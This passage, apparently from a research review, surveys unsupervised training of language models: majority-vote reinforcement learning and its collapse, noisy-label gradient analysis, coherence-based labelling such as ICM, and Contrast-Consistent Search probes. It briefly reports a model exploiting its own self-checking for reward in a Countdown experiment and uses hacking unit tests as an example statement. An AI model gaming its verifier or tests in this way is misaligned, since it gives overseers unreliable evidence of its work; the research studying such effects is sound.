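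He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, looked for settings that would avoid collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards for agreement or confidence, and varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of responses and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of a whole response made responses too short, while rewarding low uncertainty about each token made them repetitive.

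Using very few questions did prevent collapse. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 questions was stable, but training on 512 or more was not. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with few questions, the model soon settles on one answer to each, so all its responses get the same reward and training has no further effect. A large set, on their account, keeps supplying questions on which the responses disagree, and a single habit, such as always answering 1, removes all of that disagreement at once.

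He and colleagues also found that, across seven models, those that took longer to collapse gained more from ordinary training on right answers. They say developers could use this to choose a model without labels. But they define collapse as the point when fewer than 1% of the rewards are right, and measuring that requires knowing the right answers.

### Why the initial favourite tends to win

He and colleagues explain these results with a theorem about a single question. Suppose each round of training finds the best trade-off between the majority-vote reward and a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the current model. The probability of every response with the majority answer is then multiplied by e^(1/β), and all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. For the majority answer as a whole, this means:

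new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

If β is 1 and the majority answer starts with a probability of 40%, that probability rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over the first three rounds and reaches 99% after five. Real training makes only part of this change in each round.

The odds rise as if a new independent witness had testified in each round, although each round only repeats the opinion of one model.

According to the theorem, the probability of the initial majority answer approaches 100%, whether or not that answer is right. The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every step makes it more probable. These assumptions are not quite enough, because a probability can keep rising and still level off below 100%.

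If these assumptions held for every question, training would leave the model exactly as accurate as its initial vote. But Zuo and colleagues' models became more accurate than their initial votes, and the models that answered 1 to everything became far less accurate, so the majority answers to many questions must have changed in both cases. The theorem therefore explains well how a model settles on an answer to one question in isolation, but it doesn't explain how training on one question affects the others.

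He et al.'s own experiments show both effects. They trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, and rewarded it for confidence instead of agreement. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in its initial answer. But when they trained it on each of six other problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong responses, its answers to two problems it hadn't been trained on changed from wrong to right.

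### A race between close answers

The majority answer can also change by luck. If two answers are almost equally probable, the less probable one will sometimes win a vote, and the reward then makes it more probable. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculated how often this decides the outcome. When training steps are small and each answer's probability can change separately, the runner-up ends up winning with a probability of about:

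P(Z > gap ÷ (σ × √η))

Z is a random number from the standard normal distribution, and the gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' starting probabilities. η is the step size, and σ measures how random the votes are. In one of the paper's examples, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. Halving the step size would lower this to about 23%, because each lucky vote would matter less. Smaller steps make the initial favourite more likely to win, which helps only if the favourite is right.

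In a real network, all the answers depend on shared parameters. Making an unpopular answer less probable can lower the probability of one of the two leading answers more than the other, so the answer that starts in second place may be more likely to win. Hwang and colleagues measured these connections between answers in three models before training them on multiple-choice questions. They used the measurements to predict which answer the model would settle on for each question, and their predictions were better than those of a statistical model they had fitted to the actual outcomes.

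On 1,792 of the questions where training continued for 300 steps, one answer reached 95%, and no other answer ever overtook it. The calculation does not depend on which answer is true. These questions had single-token answers, though, and long maths solutions may leave more room for later changes.

### Keeping other answers alive

Developers often try to prevent this with exploration, a change to the training that keeps probability spread over several answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how strong the exploration has to be. In their simplest case, the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample would agree with it, and exploration pulls all the answers towards equal probability.

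With ten possible answers and an exploration strength below 0.1, the model almost always commits to the answer that starts out most probable. Above about 0.28, all ten answers end up equally probable. Between those values, the result depends on the starting probabilities. If the leading answer starts at 30% and the others share the rest equally, exploration strength has to exceed 0.23 to stop the model from committing. Once the leading answer reaches 50%, exploration strength has to exceed 0.28. Exploration is therefore most effective early in training.

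Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration that treats all answers alike never changes how they rank by probability. If a wrong answer starts at 60% and the right one at 30%, exploration can keep the right answer among the samples but can't make it the more likely of the two. The proof is about average changes on a single question, so a lucky vote or training on other questions could still reverse the order.

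In tests on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse. It raised the chance that at least one of 32 responses was right, but lowered the chance that any given response was right. That is worthwhile only if something other than the vote can pick out the right response.

### When wrong votes do no harm

He and colleagues trained a model on 32 questions for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes was right, yet the model had become more accurate on separate AIME and AMC problems and hadn't collapsed. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that wrong votes simply teach wrong answers.

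Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation. The training program computes an update to the model's parameters for each question in a batch, then adds the updates together before changing the model. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore matters mainly if its update points in the same direction as those from other wrong labels.

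A hundred errors of equal size in unrelated directions add up to only about ten times one error. If they all point the same way, they add up to a hundred times one error. In general, for B pushes of typical size s, the squared size of their sum is:

B × s² × (1 + (B − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average alignment between two pushes, which is 0 if their directions are unrelated and 1 if they are the same. The expression in brackets also appears in the formula for how many independent answers a set of correlated samples counts as, where a high correlation made agreement almost worthless. When the alignment between pushes is low, errors do almost no harm.

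Suppose that 30% of the labels are wrong, that each error is as large as a correct push, and that the correct pushes have an average alignment of 0.02 with one another. If the errors are unrelated to one another, their total is 22% as large as the correct update in a batch of 256 questions and 8% as large in a batch of 2,560. If the errors are as well aligned as the correct pushes, their total is 35% and 31% as large for the same two batch sizes, and it stays above 30% however large the batch.

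Wilson and colleagues measured these directions in Qwen3-4B-Base. On questions where the majority answer was right, the correct pushes had an average alignment of 0.022. The errors from majority voting had an average alignment of about 0.0004, roughly what a random reward would produce. Across five models, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the average update from right answers, within the margin of error. In the first batch, the update raised expected accuracy on 82% of the 76 questions whose own labels were wrong.

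They then changed some of the correct rewards, either at random or by a rule that reversed the rewards of the longest right responses and the shortest wrong ones. The table shows how closely the resulting update to Qwen3-1.7B-Base matched the correct update. A value of 1 means the two updates have the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. Sampling error can take an estimate slightly above 1.

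| Share of rewards changed | Changed at random | Changed by the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

This is strong evidence that the pattern of the errors matters more than their number. Krestnikov found a similar difference between random and consistent errors in pretraining.

Some models still tolerate wrong labels better than others. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the right answers in their training data with the model's most frequent wrong answer. On maths and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels wrong, whereas Llama models did worse once half were wrong.

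The proofs about witnesses concern several reports on the *same* claim, and they fail if the witnesses share a mistake. Wilson and colleagues' account instead requires that mistakes on *different* questions have nothing in common. A model could meet this condition even if it gave the same wrong answer to a chemistry question in all its samples, which would completely violate the independence condition for witnesses. The samples' agreement would be worthless as evidence for that answer, but the mistake would hardly affect what the model learned from the other questions.

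A false rule that the model applies to thousands of problems would violate both conditions. So would a habit of answering 1, because rewarding that answer on one question presumably encourages it on all the others. If the errors start out unrelated and become correlated as training continues, the account fits both the early gains and the later collapse.

Wilson and colleagues didn't observe that change directly, and their runs were short. After 20 steps of training on majority votes, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 with a single response had risen by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from training on correct answers. Its accuracy with a vote over 64 responses rose much less, from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% after training on correct answers. So majority-vote training mostly taught the model to reach in one try an answer it could already find by voting.

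Training did more than that on some questions. Of 66 hard problems that the original model's majority vote got wrong, the trained model's majority vote got 13 right, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. But the errors from successive steps were already slightly aligned, and they accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would. The 20 steps covered about 5,000 questions, whereas Shafayat and colleagues' model had seen 6,400 to 9,600 when its accuracy on DAPO peaked. The account still needs to be tested in the period when models collapse.

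### Changing the vote or bringing in other information

Most of the proposed remedies keep the vote and adjust it. *MS-TTRL* (2026) reviews several and notes that answer frequency remains central to most of them. For example, *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to responses when the model is confident in each step of the reasoning. It reports relative improvements of 13.1% on AIME 2025 and 8.1% on AMC.

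Shafayat and colleagues took all the labels from the original model before training began. The model could then no longer earn a high reward by answering 1 to everything, because the labels didn't change to match. Training became much more stable, and the model performed about as well as with fresh votes. But Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model produced much less of the correct update than fresh votes did, even though they were nearly as accurate.

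Another approach is to train only on easier questions. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of the DAPO questions on which the original model's responses agreed with each other most, and saw no collapse in three passes through them. Choosing questions this way doesn't require knowing the right answers, but it leaves out the hard questions people most want help with.

None of these methods can identify a question the model consistently gets wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes AMC problems that a model's initial vote had solved but that the model failed to learn during training and sometimes got worse at. The paper attributes this to repeated rewards for wrong majority answers.

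Even a little outside information can help determine when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and used it to stop training close to peak performance on all their test sets. Stopping there preserves the early gains but doesn't help the model improve beyond them.

A verifier can supply new information throughout training. A computer can run a program on test cases, a proof checker can check every step of a formal proof, and a numerical calculation can test a proposed solution to an integral. A wrong proof fails the check however often the model produces it. He and colleagues argue that rewards from verifiers are more promising for long training runs because the checker doesn't become less reliable as the model changes.

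They tested a halfway case with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model proposed a solution and then judged whether it was right, and was rewarded according to that judgment. After about 200 steps the judgments became less accurate as the model started to exploit its own checking, but they later recovered. The share of puzzles it solved kept rising throughout. For an instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, that share rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

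He and colleagues call this an external reward, although the verdict comes from the same model. It works because checking a sum is much easier than finding one. Even so, the version without instruction tuning learned from only one of the two checking prompts they tried.

A verifier would also make exploration more useful, since it could pick out a right answer that exploration had kept among the samples. But this only works for tasks that have a verifier, such as writing programs or formal proofs, and not for judging which of two legal arguments is stronger.

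## Experiments that train a model on labels chosen for coherence

Some methods compare a model's judgments on different questions or statements, pick labels that fit together and train the model on them. The comparison can expose mistakes that a majority vote over answers to a single question misses, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time may still contradict it when answering a related question.

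### Self-training on texts by simulated authors

Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, argued that language models contradict themselves because their training text has many authors. Suppose three authors rank three tennis players from tallest to shortest. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Each author is consistent, but two of the three think A is taller than B, two think B is taller than C, and two think C is taller than A. A model whose confidence in each claim matches the share of authors who hold it will therefore contradict itself. Social choice theorists call this a discursive dilemma.

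Researchers trained small models from scratch on an artificial language that can only express rankings of 200 items. They simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors, each of which produced about 100,000 short texts. When most authors had a view on a sentence, the model's degree of belief in it was close to the share of authors who agreed with it. Models also contradicted themselves more often when their authors' combined views were more contradictory (correlation 0.54).

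Each model then trained for 600 steps on its own continuations of sentences to which it assigned a high probability. The authors' texts had contained short chains of inference, so the continuations often included conclusions too. Sometimes the model had assigned these conclusions a low probability, and training on them raised that probability. In one group of societies, with 15 authors who disagreed a lot, the share of inconsistent triples like the one about the tennis players fell from about 15% to under 4%. Further training on the authors' texts had no comparable effect.

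These experiments don't show any gain in accuracy, because the items have no real order for the models to be right or wrong about. Betz and Richardson suggest adding a "ground truth" in future work. Removing contradictions can also lower the share of judgments that are right, as with the 100 lottery tickets labelled "will lose".

In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), a follow-up with 60 models, Betz and Richardson found that self-training also improved most measures of probabilistic consistency. They then introduced a sentence that contradicted something all of a model's authors had agreed on. Models that kept training on their own writing came to believe the new sentence fully, adjusted their other beliefs to fit it, and stayed largely consistent. Models that trained on the new sentence without writing their own texts became much less consistent.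 Self-training therefore helped the models work out what followed from the new sentence, but it would have done so even if the sentence were false.

### Using contradictions to reject statements

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, tested a similar idea on real claims. Their model writes a statement, then others that follow from it or contradict it, and estimates the probability that each is true. A program finds the most probable set of true-or-false labels that contains no contradictions, and they train the model on those labels.

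Suppose the model gives "country music originated in the UK" a probability of 60%. It gives 10% to an implication, "the UK is famous for country music", and 90% to a conflicting statement, "country music originated in the American South". If the original statement is true, the implication must be true and the conflicting statement false, so the score is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.006. If the original is false, the other two can take their most probable values, so the score is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324. The second score is higher, so the program marks the original statement as false, even though the model gave it a 60% probability of being true.

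Under this rule, related statements can count against the original statement but never in its favour. An implication to which the model assigns a high probability doesn't help the original, because it could be true even if the original were false. The method therefore uses incoherence to detect mistakes, which is better supported than using coherence to confirm truths. But it multiplies the probabilities as if the model's errors were independent, so one misconception that lowers the probabilities of several implications of a true statement counts against that statement several times.

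Llama-2-7B correctly judged 71.7% of the claims in CREAK, a fact-checking dataset, before this training and 83.5% afterwards. Training without the consistency step gave 77.5%, and training only on the model's verdicts about its original statements, not related ones, gave 80.0%. These are averages over three runs, with a spread of about 3 to 5 points, so the six-point benefit from the consistency step is encouraging but not certain.

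Akyürek and colleagues also prove that training makes the model more likely to answer a question correctly if two conditions hold. The model's answers to related questions must be right with a probability of at least p, and seeing a correct related answer must, on average, multiply its chance of answering the original question correctly by at least 1/p. For example, if p is 80% and the model answers the original question correctly 40% of the time, seeing a correct related answer must raise that to at least 50% on average. The proof covers a simplified version of the method without the consistency step, so it supports learning from related answers that are mostly right, but doesn't show that making answers consistent helps.

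### How ICM scores and searches for labels

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) labels a whole dataset at once. It scores a set of labels as follows:

score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The sum is the mutual predictability of the labels, and α sets how much it counts. Wen and colleagues usually set α to 50.

Without the second term, giving every item the same label often scores best. A pretrained model continues patterns, so if a prompt contains a hundred examples that all end in "True", the model will predict "True" for the next one almost regardless of its content. Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* when they trained a model to maximise the joint probability of its answers, so they added a reward for using all the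 possible answers equally often. With Llama 3.1 8B, their method raised accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points across 13 language tasks, and on six of them it was as accurate as training on correct labels.

That reward assumes that the right answers are evenly split. It is so strong that, with two possible answers, a perfectly predictable set split 90 to 10 would score lower than an evenly split set whose labels had a typical probability of only 3%. ICM relies on contradictions rather than assuming an even split, so it needs items that can contradict one another, such as two different answers to the same maths problem.

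There are too many possible sets of labels to check, so ICM builds one up step by step:

1. It labels eight items at random.
2. It picks another item, usually one with a logical connection to an item it has already labelled, and gives it the label the model finds most probable given the current labels.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent ways of labelling the conflicting pair and adopts the best one if that raises the score.
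4. If the total score has risen, it keeps the changes. If the score has fallen, it keeps them with probability e^(change ÷ T), where T gradually decreases.

It then repeats the last three steps and can return to items it has already labelled. Keeping some changes that lower the score helps the search escape dead ends. T starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 after 1,000 steps, so the chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by five points falls from 61% to 2%.

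Wen and colleagues started the search with eight labels, as a compromise between labelling every item and labelling none. Labelling every item at the start often trapped the search in a poor solution, whether the labels were random or the model's own guesses. With no starting labels, the model had too little information about the task and did little better than chance.

### An example with four statements

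Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of statements. The first pair is that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The second makes the same comparison, in both directions, between hacking unit tests (cheating on a program's automatic checks) and writing correct code. Exactly one statement in each pair must be true. The probabilities below are invented. Each contradictory pair lowers the score by two points because the formula counts it once in each direction.

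| Statements labelled true | Probability of each label, given the other three | Predictability × 50 | Penalty for contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 95% | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 94% | −12.4 | 0 | −12.4 |
| Lying and hacking are more harmless | 80% | −44.6 | 0 | −44.6 |
| Honesty and hacking are more harmless | 30% | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |

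Labelling everything true is the most predictable option, but it ranks below the correct labels because it contains contradictions. Reversing every correct label is just as consistent as the correct labelling, and it ranks lower only because the correct labels fit what the pretrained model has learned about the word "harmless".

The penalty for a contradiction is also small. With α at 50, it lowers the score only as much as reducing the probability of one label from 100% to 96%. If the model had given each label in the all-true set a probability of 97% instead of 95%, that set would have had the highest score. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score still left many contradictions, so they added the repair step.

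Repairs can also correct earlier mistakes. Suppose the search starts by randomly assigning the label "true" to the statement that hacking is more harmless. It then picks the opposite statement, and the model labels it true as well. The repair step compares the two consistent options and keeps the one in which correct code is more harmless, so the first label changes to "false". In a test on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about popular misconceptions, ICM's accuracy fell only moderately when all the starting labels were wrong.

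### Results on standard tasks

Wen and colleagues labelled 2,000 to 2,600 training items for each of three standard tasks. The model had to judge whether a solution to a school maths problem was right (GSM8K), whether an answer was true (TruthfulQA), and which of two replies to a user was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). They used Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and the 70B version for the other tasks. A fourth task was to say which of two blog posts was by a man. The table shows accuracy on separate test items.

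| Task | No training | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Alpaca | 50% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Author's gender | about 65% | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

Models trained on ICM's labels scored within about a point of models trained on correct labels, wherever correct labels were available for comparison. They also outscored models trained on labels from GPT-4o, a stronger model with extensive training on human feedback. Wen and colleagues thought these results were "too good to be true", so they repeated the experiment on a copy of the data with the correct labels removed, and one of them replicated the findings with different code and a different model.

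On Alpaca, the correct answer is the one that a majority of four people preferred, and each human training label came from one person. ICM's labels were therefore better than one person's opinion at predicting what a group would prefer. This is useful for training an assistant, but it isn't evidence about truth in the way the GSM8K result is.

Wen and colleagues chose the gender task because pretrained models are much better at it than people. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time on 100 test pairs, compared with about 80% for ICM. The human labels were perfectly consistent, since someone who picks one post from each pair can't contradict themselves. But the labels were often wrong, and examples that used them didn't bring out the model's full ability.

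### An assistant without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to help train a general assistant. They had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model (a model that scores replies) on those labels, then used reinforcement learning to train an assistant to write replies that the reward model scored highly. For comparison, they trained another assistant the same way using Anthropic's high-quality human labels.

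The standard version of ICM puts all the labelled items in one prompt, which isn't possible when each item is thousands of tokens long. The version used in this experiment splits the items into groups, trains a model on all but one group, uses that model to relabel the remaining group, and repeats this for every group. It resolves each contradiction by keeping the label with the highest confidence.

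The two assistants did equally well on average. The one trained without human labels was better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and coding. The first version of the work was more favourable to ICM. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a June 2025 summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, reported that an assistant based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart.

The reward models show a similar change. With 5,000 training pairs, ICM did slightly better than human labels for Claude 3.5 Haiku but worse for Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult sets of comparisons, most reward models were close to chance, while the Sonnet reward model trained on human labels was right 66% of the time. Wen and colleagues still expect ICM to beat human labels once models are better than people at the task. That is plausible for tasks like guessing an author's gender, but of these two models,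 ICM beat human labels only with the less capable one.

Another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored the assistants' replies. The experiment therefore measured how well the replies matched the preferences Anthropic had trained into that model, not how many of their claims were true.

### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and that poem always counted as the "better" one. ICM was given only the instruction to judge which poem was better, and it did no better than chance.

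Labels that favour poems mentioning the sun would be perfectly consistent, and a model that saw enough of them could probably work out the rule and predict the rest. But many other sets of labels are coherent too, and nothing in the task indicates that the sun matters. This is the old objection from alternative systems. ICM finds the coherent labels that best match the model's own idea of a good poem, so it works only if the desired property is already salient to the model. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei have since applied ICM to moral questions, where it is harder to say which idea is right.

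### What produced the gains

Wen and colleagues attribute most of ICM's success to mutual predictability. When they removed the logical consistency checks, results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search almost always gave every item the same label.

They also checked whether the models just tolerate wrong labels. They took a set of correct labels, changed some at random until the set was only as accurate as ICM's, and used each set as examples in a prompt. ICM's labels worked better. Wilson and colleagues found the opposite in reinforcement learning, where random errors did the least harm. Random errors may do more harm in a prompt because they can fall on obvious cases and confuse the model about the task, whereas ICM's errors probably fall on cases where the model is unsure anyway.

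In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested simpler methods on the same tasks. Their team included Fabien Roger, who had also worked on ICM. They compared the untrained model's score with that of a model given correct labels, and measured how much of the gap each method closed. If the untrained model scores 50% and the model given correct labels scores 80%, a method that scores 74% closes 80% of the gap.

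The simplest method put a few examples with random labels in the prompt, which closed 53 to 93% of the gap, depending on the task. Fine-tuning the model on the labels it gave with these prompts closed 62 to 96%. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy with correct examples. Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so this improvement can't come from their coherence. The examples presumably help by showing the model the kind of question and the format.

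On GSM8K, random labels raised the model's score to only about 61%, while correct labels raised it to about 68%. To close the rest of the gap, Shrivastava and colleagues used bootstrapping, in which the model labels some items and then uses those labels as examples to label others. They also removed contradictions after each round. Together these steps closed 83 to 100% of the gap with prompting and 91 to 99% with fine-tuning. Using only the model's most confident labels as examples made little further difference.

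Removing contradictions helps because it makes the model compare statements that it would otherwise judge separately. Suppose a model gives "reply A is better" a probability of 70% and "reply B is better" 60%. If it labels each statement separately, it marks both true, and exactly one label is right. If it marks only the more probable statement true, both labels are right or both are wrong. Accuracy then exceeds 50% if the model ranks the statements correctly in more than half of such pairs. For Alpaca and GSM8K, fine-tuning on the untrained model's guesses with the contradictions removed worked almost as well as fine-tuning on correct labels.

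None of these methods calculates mutual predictability, but bootstrapping may increase it indirectly because each new label depends on earlier ones, as Shrivastava and colleagues point out. Qiu and colleagues treat bootstrapping and ICM as two ways of optimising coherence. So fit between labels may still matter, but the comparison shows that ICM's elaborate search is mostly unnecessary on these tasks, and that much of the gain comes from showing the model what the task is. In an online discussion of Wen and colleagues' work, a researcher supervising the follow-up experiments wrote that he had become "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another commenter, who had been replicating ICM, thought that consistency and the wording of the task mattered more.

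### Problems with the original comparison

Shrivastava and colleagues found several reasons to treat ICM's published results with caution:

- **The prompts had a flaw.** They ended with a space, after which Llama models tend to expect a number instead of a word. Removing the space slightly improved the untrained model and improved prompts with random labels more. On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% for the untrained model, where Wen and colleagues had reported about 65%, though they weren't sure that the prompt explained the whole difference. At 75%, the model was already far better than people without ICM.
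- **The TruthfulQA check used the correct labels.** It required two answers to the same question to have the same label if both were true or both were false. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the answers include London, Rome and Moscow. If the model knows that London is wrong, the check forces it to mark the others wrong too. This may have raised ICM's accuracy, so its 90.9% is weaker evidence than its result on GSM8K.
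- **ICM was hard to reproduce.** Using the published code and the original settings, they saw ICM's labels for Alpaca reach about 75% accuracy and then fall to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 items. On the gender task, accuracy rose to about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Someone without correct labels wouldn't know when to stop.

ICM also needs a lot of computation, because each step recalculates the probability of every existing label. Labelling 256 items takes at least 33,000 calculations by the model, and labelling 1,000 takes at least 500,000. ICM took hours to label 256 items with the 70B model, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

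The simpler methods also scale poorly to larger training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 items to about 30,000, accuracy with correct labels rose by about 10 points. Accuracy with the model's own labels mostly didn't rise, and in some cases it collapsed to 50 to 55% within two passes through the data. Fixing the labels before training prevented the collapse, but the extra data still didn't improve accuracy. They didn't test ICM at this size. The likely explanation is that a small set of labels mainly shows the model how to use what it already knows, while tens of thousands of correct labels also teach it something new.

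All these comparisons also used favourable data, with similar numbers of true and false items, clear right answers, and no misleading feature that stood out more than the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that no method they tried did reliably well without those advantages.

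## Tests built so that the most coherent answer is not the true one

On most benchmarks, the true labels are also the coherent labels that a model picks up most easily, so high accuracy doesn't show whether a method is finding the truth or just the labels that stand out most. Some researchers have built datasets that separate the two, for example by adding a character whose opinions are often wrong but as coherent as the truth. They first used such datasets to test a method that looks for truth in a model's internal activity instead of its answers.

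### Contrast-Consistent Search

A model that repeats a popular misconception may still represent internally that the claim is false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find this representation without using any labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), is the one that Hess and Levine later proposed to extend. It has four steps:

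1. Turn each question into two texts with opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the most obvious difference between them would be the final word.
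4. Train a probe that takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability that the text is true.

Write y for the probability that the probe gives the "Yes" text and n for the probability that it gives the "No" text. Training minimises the average of this loss over all the questions:

(y + n − 1)² + (the smaller of y and n)²

The first term rewards consistency and the second rewards confidence. The probe's final answer is "yes" if the average of y and 1 − n is above 0.5.

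Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly, and adjusting their answers so that half were "yes", gave 67.2%. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions that had been answered wrongly. This didn't mislead most of the models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on that model stayed above 82%.

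The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two verdicts means "true", because swapping y and n leaves it unchanged. Burns and colleagues used labels to choose the more accurate reading, though they also describe a way to choose without labels. They expected CCS to find truth because they thought few other features in a model would be consistent in this way.

### Why any yes-or-no feature satisfies the loss

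Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions, not just truth. Let h be 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for the rest, and take a probe with y = h and n = 1 − h. The first term is then (h + 1 − h − 1)², which is 0. The second is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answers depend only on the feature.

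For example, suppose that Alice has an opinion on each of four questions. One probe reports the truth and another reports what Alice thinks:

| Question | True answer | Alice's answer | Truth probe (y, n) | Alice probe (y, n) | Loss of each probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | No | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
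| Is the sun a planet? | No | Yes | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |

Alice is wrong about half the questions, but a probe that tracks her answers does as well as one that tracks the true answers. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible sets of answers, and for each set there is a probe with zero loss. This result is a mathematical version of the alternative systems objection.

A further theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Reversing a probe's answers on any set of questions, by replacing y and n with 1 − y and 1 − n, leaves the loss unchanged, provided that the second term treats confidence near 0 and near 1 alike. The original formula doesn't do this. With the second term corrected, a probe that gives y = 0.9 and n = 0.2 has a loss of 0.02, and so does one that gives y = 0.1 and n = 0.8.

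These theorems show that such probes are possible, but not that training will find them. A probe can only use features that the model's activations represent in a suitable form, and most arbitrary sets of answers probably don't correspond to one. Burns and colleagues could accept both theorems and still maintain that truth is one of the few consistent features a model represents.

### What the search finds in practice

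Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, had to classify as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance. Many of the probes instead identified the added word perfectly.

They then tried a prompt closer to ordinary text. It described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and attributed a randomly chosen opinion of each review to her. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion, regardless of the review's content. The effect was weaker in an instruction-tuned model, where it became clear only after the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

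In another test, the prompt included an explanation that Alice opposes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company, but not her opinion on the item being judged. Almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies and the right answer for other topics. This evidence is weaker, because two simpler methods stayed accurate and the effect didn't appear in the instruction-tuned model.

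The probes weren't following the truth, but they may not have represented Alice's beliefs either. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the film test, a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one in Alice's opinion.

One of the simpler methods was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most and does not use consistency. CCS and PCA agreed much more often than two independent methods with the same accuracy would. Farquhar and colleagues also cite a calculation by Emmons that PCA was 97 to 98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. CCS's early success was therefore mostly evidence that truth stood out in those datasets rather than evidence that consistency is a good guide to truth.

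More consistency rules might help, since a probe for "Banana" would fail a check on "rain and wind" and "rain or wind". Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and the features that represent those beliefs could pass the extra checks too. Burns has suggested that there may be few enough of these features to examine one by one, while Farquhar and colleagues expect many. None of their experiments tests this, and since real people contradict themselves, stricter checks might exclude some of these features.

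In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), Laurito, Maiya and colleagues tried to remove distracting features by sorting the pairs of activations into clusters and subtracting each cluster's average. But when Canavan and colleagues applied this method to maths problems that came with a professor's opinion, it hardly improved accuracy.

### Features that stand out more than the truth

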